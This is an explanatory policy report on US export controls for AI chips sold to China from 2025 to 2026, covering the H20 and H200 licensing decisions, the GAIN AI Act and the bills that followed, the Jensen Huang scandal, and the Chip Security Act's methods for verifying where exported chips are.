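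The letter does not mention AI safety, loss of control, accidents, biological weapons or the spread of dangerous models. The harms it lists are China's use of AI for autonomous weapons, surveillance and faster battlefield decisions. Its argument about scarcity is that more chips should go to American companies so that they can innovate faster. Anyone who thinks those companies are already moving too fast would have trouble endorsing that argument.

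Joint letters usually stick to what all the signatories believe, and Cass or Pottinger may have had no interest in signing a warning about runaway AI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Carson's group had made the same case about competition with China when it wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security on its own. Carson's comments in the press release for the July letter, quoted by MacKenzie, are also about China's army. Either he thought this argument was the most likely to work on the Trump administration or he found it the most convincing, and the documents fit both explanations.

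Five Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, sent a separate letter objecting to "trading away key technological advantages as if they are concessions in a trade negotiation", according to Export Compliance Daily. Carson's group was in an awkward position because it had recommended the H20 restriction partly as leverage in the trade dispute, and a government that gets leverage from a restriction will at some point be tempted to trade it away.

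### The case for selling

Nvidia argues that China will have AI chips whatever Washington does, and that Chinese developers will buy from Huawei if they cannot buy from Nvidia. Huawei would then use the money and experience to make better chips, which it could also sell in other countries. Sales by Nvidia would keep Chinese developers writing software for its chips and dependent on an American supplier, because moving that software to another company's chips takes a lot of work. The sales would also give Nvidia more money for research.

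"Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," Huang told investors in 2025, as quoted in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He valued the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion. He has accepted that national security requires some limits on sales, and the administration, in its version of the argument, also held that the best chips should stay at home. Lutnick summarized this position bluntly when he talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, agreed that the government should control the most advanced chips but did not want to miss the chance to spread American technology worldwide.

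Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, but some people without one also doubt that the controls work. *Great Power Antinomies*, a left-wing critique of American policy, presents the success of DeepSeek's R1 as a dilemma for the hawks. If the controls kept American chips away from DeepSeek, the company didn't need them, and if it got the chips illegally, the controls had failed. This leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek used chips it could buy legally. Chinese companies could legally buy the H20 until April 2025, and the House committee says H20s helped make R1, which would be evidence that the controls were too loose.

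John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, argued in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July that the H20 should be compared with the chips that Chinese companies can make in large numbers, rather than with those Americans can buy, and that it was far better than the Chinese chips. He proposed a "floating technical benchmark" that would rise as Chinese chips improved. Cass had a more basic objection to the hope of making China dependent. He said American executives had been handing over technology for years, believing it would secure them a place in the Chinese market. "They were duped, and then discarded as soon as China developed indigenous alternatives," he said.

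The number of chips sold is also a problem. China will become dependent on American chips only if its companies buy a lot of them, but those purchases give it the computing power the controls are meant to deny. Moolenaar's benchmark is an attempt at compromise, and Lutnick sought something similar when he talked about selling China just enough chips.

### From the H20 to the H200

In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the companies gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said officials had not published any regulation implementing the arrangement, Fortune (2025) reported. A few Chinese customers had licences by then, but Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the quarter just ended. H20 sales in the next quarter were about $50 million, according to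 VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, or roughly 1 percent of what they had been in the spring.

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October and said they had discussed chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced ones. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra). The H200 is a full-strength chip from Nvidia's previous generation, whereas the H20 is a weakened version made for China. The Council on Foreign Relations described the H200 as far more powerful than anything American firms had been selling there. Sacks had defended the H20 as a heavily deprecated product, but that defence did not apply to the H200.

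The licensing rule followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced default refusal with case-by-case review of applications for any chip with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, is well within both limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

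An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. Its total shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any users in China, Russia and several other countries who would access the chips remotely. Military use remains forbidden. These conditions address fairly directly the complaint about scarcity in the July letter. They do less to keep the chips from the Chinese army, because the U.S. government is relying on Chinese companies to report who their customers are.

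The government collects its 25 percent through an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the country first. There an independent laboratory tests a sample, and the government charges the tariff on chips that are not for American use. Trump ordered the tariff the day before the rule took effect (White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose to tax imports.

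Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Before the decision, the Institute for Progress had warned in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that large H200 sales would depart substantially from the administration's own strategy of keeping powerful computing away from rivals.

### What China let its companies buy

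Lutnick's remark about addiction offended Chinese officials. It recalled the opium that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century. The officials told developers to avoid the H20 and use Chinese or older chips. A few weeks later, according to Phenomenal World, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Chinese officials had also said the H20 might have backdoors.

Beijing was just as reluctant about the H200. In January 2026 it signalled that it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances" (investingLive, *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions*, 2026). Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). By July Washington had licensed more buyers, but Li still described deliveries as negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but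 shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explained that each company's American licence seemed to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Many went to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the estimate of 600,000 is right, Nvidia can't have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold in that quarter, because the revenue would come to only $4,000 for each of them, and even the H20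 had cost about $12,000.

Together, those 600,000 H200s have about three times the processing power of the 1.3 million H20s that caused so much alarm in April 2025, but only a little over half the memory bandwidth. For most of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep the H200s out of Chinese data centres.

This is a problem for Nvidia's argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. If he is right, the Chinese government understood the plan and refused to go along with it. But Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. This suggests that Chinese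 developers still very much want Nvidia's chips, and have been getting some without the official sales that were supposed to keep them loyal.

The hawks' worst predictions about the H200 are mostly untested, because so few of the chips have reached the mainland.

### Doubts inside the safety movement

Blocking these sales may not make AI safer. If chips are as scarce as the July letter claimed, American companies will buy whatever China doesn't get. The total computing power used to develop AI will then stay about the same, but the companies already ahead will have more of it. That helps people who mainly fear Chinese models or want fewer organisations to have dangerous ones, but it could make things worse for people who expect the first uncontrollable AI to come from a leading American company.

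After the H200 decision, one effective altruist posted a broader objection to the export controls on the movement's forum. He argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is close, the only good response is an international pause, which depends on trust between the United States and China that the controls damage. He thought the controls made sense only to people confident that American superintelligence would turn out well for humanity, and he considered that confidence unfounded. He also doubted that China would ever accept a deal that left it permanently behind. He suggested that the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties may have come when they did because the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

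His second argument was that if superintelligence is a long way off, the restriction could make war more likely. Fear of heavy trade restrictions helps to deter countries from attacking their neighbours. He argued that by imposing an unusually severe restriction on China when it had not attacked anyone, the United States gave it less to lose from starting a war. He admitted that this argument was abstract and that he was even less sure of it than of his first.

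He also acknowledged that many people whose judgment he respected thought selling the H200 was very bad. They usually argue that an American lead leaves time for safety work, and that selling China powerful chips shortens the lead. This argument holds only if someone uses the time for safety, and the H20 restriction, the July letter and the January rule do not require any American company to do so. The argument for a pause, on the other hand, depends on both Washington and Beijing wanting one, and the sales did not bring that closer either, since Beijing turned most of the chips away.

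### The halt in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the administration issued rules against using advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News. The next day Kress told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

Kress was in charge because Huang had resigned the week before. Reporters had uncovered Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips and was under investigation over smuggling to China. Nvidia reinstated him after 11 days, at Trump's urging. In written remarks for members of the House on 1 December, Huang again defended selling to China, warning that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership". Nvidia had stopped using the American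 approvals it already had, and he did not say when it might resume sales.

Two days later Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his opening statement, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said America had to win a race "to control machine intelligence" and added, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut." Warren, the senior Democrat, used her opening statement to call for the country to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home, and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. But she said that, whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States.

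## The GAIN AI Act, its defeat and its successors

Senator Jim Banks, who questioned Jensen Huang at the hearing on 3 December 2026, had tried to limit Nvidia's sales to China a year earlier with the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but congressional negotiators removed it in December. Supporters of tighter controls returned with tougher bills in 2026, and by the time of the hearing three of those bills were close to passing in the next defence bill.

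### What the act required

The act declared it American policy to refuse export licences for the most powerful AI chips, including any with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The Biden administration had used the same number in its 2022 controls, and the H200's TPP is more than three times as high. But a declaration of policy only guides officials, so the act's conditions on licences mattered more.

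Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) describes the conditions in the Senate version. A company that wanted to sell advanced AI chips to a "country of concern" would have had to certify that:

- it had given public notice of the sale and offered Americans a right of first refusal, which is the chance to buy the chips instead;
- it had no backlog of American requests for those chips;
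- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would create a backlog in the following 12 months.

The company would also have had to show that it was not giving foreign buyers better prices, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Without this condition, a chipmaker could have quoted American buyers a price they were sure to refuse and then sold the chips to China for less.

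The act covered about two dozen countries of concern, including China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia and Venezuela. It also covered any country that hosted, or planned to host, a military or intelligence base linked to one of these adversaries. The act applied to chips well below the most powerful. The H20 falls far short of a TPP of 4,800, but the act still covered it because the criteria included features such as memory bandwidth.

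The main exemption was for chips that American customers did not want. Suppose Alibaba had ordered 10,000 H20s. Nvidia would have had to announce the order and offer the chips to American companies on terms at least as good as Alibaba's. If they took 4,000, Nvidia could have applied for a licence to send the other 6,000 to China, as long as no American customer was still waiting for H20s. The act would therefore have stopped nearly all sales to China during a severe shortage, but added little more than paperwork during a glut.

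### Who supported it

Banks said on Steve Bannon's podcast that nothing was more "America First" than making sure "our chips don't go to our enemies to use against us". He also had Democratic support, and in the autumn of 2025 bipartisan groups in both chambers introduced the act as a separate bill.

Two of the safety groups that had opposed the H20 sales, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended the act in the press. Brian McGrail, the Action Fund's policy lead, described it to Transformer as "America First, for AI". He and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation questioned whether Nvidia was telling the truth about its supplies. Their case, like the July letter to Lutnick, was about American access to chips and did not mention uncontrollable AI. A safety advocate could still want the act because it would leave Chinese developers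 with fewer chips, though those chips would go to American developers instead.

Some cloud companies, including Microsoft, also backed the act. They buy AI chips in huge numbers and rent them out, so they would have benefited from a rule that gave American buyers priority.

None of the companies that develop the most advanced models had made a formal public statement on the act by early October 2025, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supported export controls in general. MacKenzie's explanation was that a company that needs Nvidia's chips doesn't want to annoy Nvidia, because "they can move you to the back of the line". Anthropic may have felt freer to speak because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google.

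### Nvidia's campaign against "doomers"

Nvidia, which hoped to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year, lobbied aggressively against the act, portraying a Republican senator's proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", a mocking name for people who think AI could destroy humanity. The people who use it are often accelerationists. The quarrel between the two groups had mostly stayed in Silicon Valley until then, and many people in Washington had no idea what Nvidia was talking about.

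The company had made this attack before. It said the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls that Trump scrapped within months of its release, was based on "doomer science fiction", and then warned that the GAIN AI Act would create similar restrictions. The comparison with Biden's rule probably worried Republican senators more than the reference to doomers.

Nvidia was right that some of the act's supporters feared an AI catastrophe. But Banks is one of the Senate's best-known China hawks, and his argument does not depend on fears about AI safety. The campaign shocked Republicans who supported the act. It failed in the Senate, which passed its defence bill in early October with the act still in it.

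### Was there a shortage?

The act made sense only if Americans were having trouble getting chips. On an earnings call in late summer 2025, Huang said, "The buzz is, everything is sold out". Nvidia later explained that customers were having trouble renting chips from cloud companies, and that this did not mean Nvidia had none to sell. It said on X that H20 sales had "no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products". The technology analyst Paul Triolo thought a wait of several months might be normal for such complicated products.

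Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS disagreed. He said that since 2022 demand for Nvidia's chips had exceeded what TSMC could make, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer. McGrail made the related point that Nvidia's chips for China use the same components and factories as its chips for Americans.

Nvidia's claim was true of H20s it had already made. It had written off billions of dollars in inventory and commitments in April 2025, and selling finished chips takes nothing away from American buyers. The claim is much harder to believe about new production. The processors in the H20 and the H100 are the same size, so Nvidia uses about as much silicon on an H20 as on an H100, which has nearly seven times the processing power.

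### Other objections

Brookings published its criticism on 3 December 2025, while negotiators were finishing the defence bill. It argued first that Chinese companies would offer Nvidia less for its chips, knowing that an American buyer could take them at the last minute. Foreign chipmakers would also learn about Nvidia's deals from the public notices before the deals closed. Nvidia could avoid these problems by leaving China, but that would give its rivals a huge market.

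The effect on prices would have been small during a shortage, because Nvidia could have sold the same chips to other buyers. The public notices would have been a more serious problem, because they would have shown Huawei which Chinese companies were buying chips, and how many, without Huawei revealing anything itself. Congress could have reduced the damage by having Nvidia notify interested American buyers confidentially.

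Brookings also thought the wording was too vague. The act defined a backlog as a failure to meet requests within "commercially standard" delivery times, and officials might disagree with a company about what was standard. A company that honestly expected no shortage could look dishonest a year later if demand had jumped or a factory in Taiwan had fallen behind. This is a good objection, because a company that risks punishment for a wrong forecast will make fewer sales than the law allows. The supporters' arguments about supply do not answer it.

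Finally, Brookings argued that American AI companies were short of electricity rather than chips. It quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, who said in October 2025 that "maybe the bottleneck is power" but that it might move to chips at some point. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said her company had been short of space or power. If they were right, American companies would have turned down many of the chips that Nvidia offered them, and Nvidia could have kept selling to China. That would weaken the argument that the act would have shut Nvidia out of the Chinese market. It would also weaken the case for the act, which would have done little good if chips weren't scarce.

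Brookings discloses in its article that Amazon and Microsoft give it money. Big cloud companies stood to gain from the act, so these donations are little reason to distrust the article's opposition to it.

### How the act left the defence bill

The House and the Senate each pass their own version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and a small group of senior members then negotiates a final text. A measure that only one chamber has passed is vulnerable at this stage, because the negotiators can drop it without a public vote on it. The House version did not contain the GAIN AI Act.

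David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had been urging lawmakers to cut the act since before the Senate vote. He argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips was more important than limiting sales. Nvidia lobbied for the act's removal with White House backing, and the final text in December 2025 did not include it. A year later, Senator Elizabeth Warren credited Nvidia's Jensen Huang with the removal. "Mr. Huang lobbied hard to kill those provisions, and he won," she said, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). She didn't mention Sacks, but a company is much more likely to win a fight like this when the president's adviser supports it.

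The January rule on H200 sales then required exporters to put American orders first. The administration had adopted the central idea of the GAIN AI Act about six weeks after helping to defeat the bill. The rule included no public notice or right of first refusal, and officials could withdraw it at will, which they could not have done with a law.

### The bills of 2026

The bills that followed were less concerned with American supply and more openly intended to hold China back.

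| Bill | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give Americans first claim on chips | Dropped from the defence bill in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months; let Congress review other licences | In the planned defence package |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines | In the planned defence package |
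| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of exported chips | In the planned defence package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet | Separate bill; similar language in the AI OVERWATCH Act |

Banks championed the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the bill would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as good as the Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, in a review similar to the one for large arms sales.

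The January rule already excludes Blackwell chips from case-by-case approval, so the bar's main effect would be to stop the president from reversing that exclusion for a year and a half. The 30-day review could matter more for the H200, which the bar does not cover. Unlike the GAIN AI Act, the bill does not depend on American demand for the chips, so it would still apply in a glut.

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. The controls of October 2022 restricted American equipment, but Chinese chip factories also need machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bill would restrict the sale and servicing of these machines, which need regular maintenance and spare parts, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An early version would have banned servicing for restricted machines, but after negotiations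 the bill would instead make companies ask for American permission. It could still be expensive for ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

This bill partly addresses Nvidia's warning that export controls help Huawei, because Huawei can take over Nvidia's customers only if Chinese factories can make enough good chips. But the bill depends on the allies' cooperation, and their companies would have to give up sales for a policy made in Washington.

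The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for renting chips remotely, as when a Chinese developer uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet and never receives any goods. The House passed the bill in January 2026. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, later backed language for the AI OVERWATCH Act with the same aim. By then the administration had acted on its own, with the rules it issued on 16 November 2026.

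All this was under way well before the scandal over Huang. Chow reported in July on the plan to put three of the bills into the defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two texts.

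### The scandal over Jensen Huang

The former Megaspeed executive in the November 2026 scandal was Alice Huang, with whom Jensen Huang had had an extramarital affair. American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Jensen Huang says he does not believe she is a Chinese asset. Megaspeed rents out the computing power of advanced chips to customers that include Chinese companies. The company denies wrongdoing.

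The affair mattered to the chip bills because it made smuggling and remote access front-page news. It also drew attention to the government's own decisions. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released details of the Commerce Department's licences for the H200 and AMD's comparable chip. By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. These figures come from PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), which notes that approved chips have not necessarily been sold. Warren later told the Senate that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, but she may have been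 counting approvals.

Opponents continued to argue against the bills. On 17 November the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass the defence bill without additions that would harm the chip industry. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits. The administration had issued rules on remote access four days earlier, which he could cite as support.

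### What Huang said on 3 December

Huang had answered questions from House members for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he faced the Senate Banking Committee in public for about three hours. He apologised for falling short of Nvidia's standards. He also admitted, for the first time in public according to NPR, that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

Huang told the senators that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies, and that the leaks occur along the way. He had learned of the government's investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect some of the chips in its data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Huang still maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it believed was diverting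 them. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), a Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Huang's admission of the smuggling was awkward for Nvidia because the company's earlier denials had been part of the argument over the GAIN AI Act. In 2025 MacKenzie had said that people should take Nvidia's claims about supply "with a grain of salt", given that it was also denying the smuggling.

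Huang still wanted to sell chips to China. When Senator Katie Britt of Alabama asked why he had supported selling them to a country he considered a threat, he said that older American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government allowed it. She called this "totally unacceptable". PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) reports that Banks accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings.

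Banks had also brought up the previous year's fight at the hearing, saying Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to work against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. Whatever he had said before, it would have been very hard for him to oppose the new bills in front of that committee.

### Did the scandal change votes?

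Neither chamber had held a final vote on the package by the time of the hearing, so any effect can only be seen in what individual lawmakers said and did. The clearest case is Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee. The leaders of both chambers had already agreed to add the three bills to the defence bill and needed only his approval. He backed the measures for the first time on the morning of the hearing, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He then told Huang that the export-control bills of McCormick, Banks and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska belonged in the defence bill, and that he hoped Huang would be "full throated" in supporting them.

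Given the timing, the scandal probably helped persuade Scott, or at least made it harder for him to hold out. In his opening statement, which Hendrix transcribed, he instead cited concerns that members of both parties had been raising for several months about smuggling, foreign middlemen and remote access. Both explanations could be true. The scandal doesn't explain the positions of Warren, who supported all three bills and had opposed chip sales since at least the H20 decision, or Banks, who had been fighting for restrictions since 2025.

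The scandal also weakened the two opponents who had beaten the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia could no longer claim in its lobbying that it had been wrongly accused of letting its chips reach China. The White House was more divided. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Trump had called Huang twice while Huang was out of his job, and that during the hearing Trump posted that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important. But a White House spokesman made what sounds a lot like the argument for the GAIN AI Act, telling Newsweek that the most advanced chips had to go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies", and that this was nothing new.

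### Where the package stands

The three bills are not law. According to Faisal, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, congressional leaders had agreed as of 4 December 2026 to include them in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 and expected to release the text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the defence bill and the president would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law if they are in the final text. However, the GAIN AI Act also had the Senate's support in autumn 2025, and it was dropped at this same stage.

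### What the safety groups contributed

The argument about scarce chips appeared in the July 2025 letter to Lutnick, before Banks introduced his bill. He may have taken the idea from the letter, but its signatories also included people close to his politics, such as Oren Cass and Matt Pottinger, and any of them could have suggested it to him.

After that, the groups' visible work was to endorse the bill, explain it to reporters and dispute Nvidia's statements about its supplies. This helped Banks because the AI companies that might have confirmed a shortage were reluctant to speak. The groups had much less money than Nvidia. Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the group's work on every subject, whereas Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting one bill. At the hearing, Banks and Warren described that fight as Congress against Nvidia.

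The groups may have made more difference in 2025 and 2026 than the results suggest. They supported restrictions in both years, lost the first time, and were close to winning the second time only after a scandal they had nothing to do with. But when the scandal broke, Congress already had three detailed bills, sponsors in both parties and a plan for passing them that was at least four months old. The hawks in Congress could probably have produced most of this without help, though, especially the MATCH Act, which continues a policy that officials had been pursuing since 2022.

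The safety groups probably helped to keep attention on the issue between the two defence bills, and they had given Congress good reasons to doubt Nvidia before Huang's admission provided a stronger one. But the scandal is a more convincing explanation than their work for Scott's support and Nvidia's silence, the two things missing in December 2025.

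## The Chip Security Act and the tracking of exported chips

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the planned defence package, would make the Commerce Department require checks on whether exported AI chips are still where they are supposed to be. China hawks want these checks mainly to stop smuggling. AI safety advocates want to stop smuggling too, but some also want the checks because, if the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, each would need to know where the other's chips were and what they were being used for.

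### The smuggling problem

Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because nobody tracks most chips after the first sale.

Criminal cases give firmer figures for small parts of the trade. Justice Department investigations found that smuggling rings had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to MEXC. In March 2026 the department charged three people with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This is apparently the same case in which a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted that month. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment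 gave the bill new urgency. If prosecutors are right about the amount, one group tried to send China about as much as Nvidia sold there legally in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

The routes in five American cases involved companies that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods (EconoTimes, 2026). According to a Reuters story cited in OODA Loop's *Nvidia*, American officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. Such devices can help investigators follow a suspect shipment but are no use for monitoring hundreds of thousands of chips over several years.

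American investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Jensen Huang scandal, smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed denies doing so. It also rents computing power to Chinese customers. A location check could expose a chip moved to China, but it would not detect a Chinese company remotely using a chip that stayed in an approved data centre.

### Measuring distance by delay

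The best-known method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. Before the chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key in it that nobody should be able to copy.
2. After export, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The server signs the message so that the chip can confirm where it came from.
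3. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and stops the clock. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old answer.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond a signal takes to make the round trip between the server and the chip. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Radio signals cover nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector might use a limit of 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out mainland China.

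The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but nobody can make it seem closer, because no signal can travel faster than light. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves little about where it is. If the answer reaches Singapore after 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, including Jakarta and Shanghai. The system needs servers fairly close to the data centres it monitors to narrow this range.

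Even with nearby servers, it would be hard to detect chips moving across some borders. Hong Kong, which reportedly held about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in November 2026, is next to the mainland city of Shenzhen. Moving a chip 30 kilometres across that border would add about 0.3 milliseconds to the signal's round trip, a difference that ordinary network delays could hide.

The method also can't show who is using a chip or what for. If a chip doesn't respond, it may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, a computer near the server can respond quickly in place of a chip in Beijing.

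### How the bill changed

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025. The lead Democrat is Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist. Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. Legis1 lists 30 backers, 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had urged members to vote for it. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), but many safety advocates would rather prevent that race.

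The bill had already become less demanding by then. The original text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga later drafted two versions as amendments to defence bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The final defence bill may change the wording again.

| | May 2025 | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
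|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, after a report at 210 days and proposed rules at 270 |
| What the checks must do | Verify location | Permit location verification | Verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Reporting of diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | Officials may require it |
| Study of further methods | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then annually for three years |
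| Adoption of methods the study recommends | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |

The requirement to verify location became much looser. The June amendment would accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that keeps them under secure control, or from another organisation that officials consider reliable;
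- location checks using messages from a trusted server;
- other methods that show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Auditors can see the chips and ask who is using them, which a delay measurement cannot show. But they learn only what was there on the day of the visit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), published on the AI safety forum LessWrong, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors use surprise visits. Audits also need the owner's cooperation. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to inspect some of its chips.

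An attestation depends on trusting the company that gives it. Accepting one may be reasonable for a big American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia, and would spare the company a lot of trouble. An attestation from the kind of front company that appears in smuggling cases would provide very little assurance.

The June amendment changed the reporting rule in two ways. The original bill would have required a company with a licence to tell officials if it got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Under the amendment, officials could demand a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, so an unexplained failure to respond might be enough. This rule would be stronger in practice, but officials could choose not to impose it.

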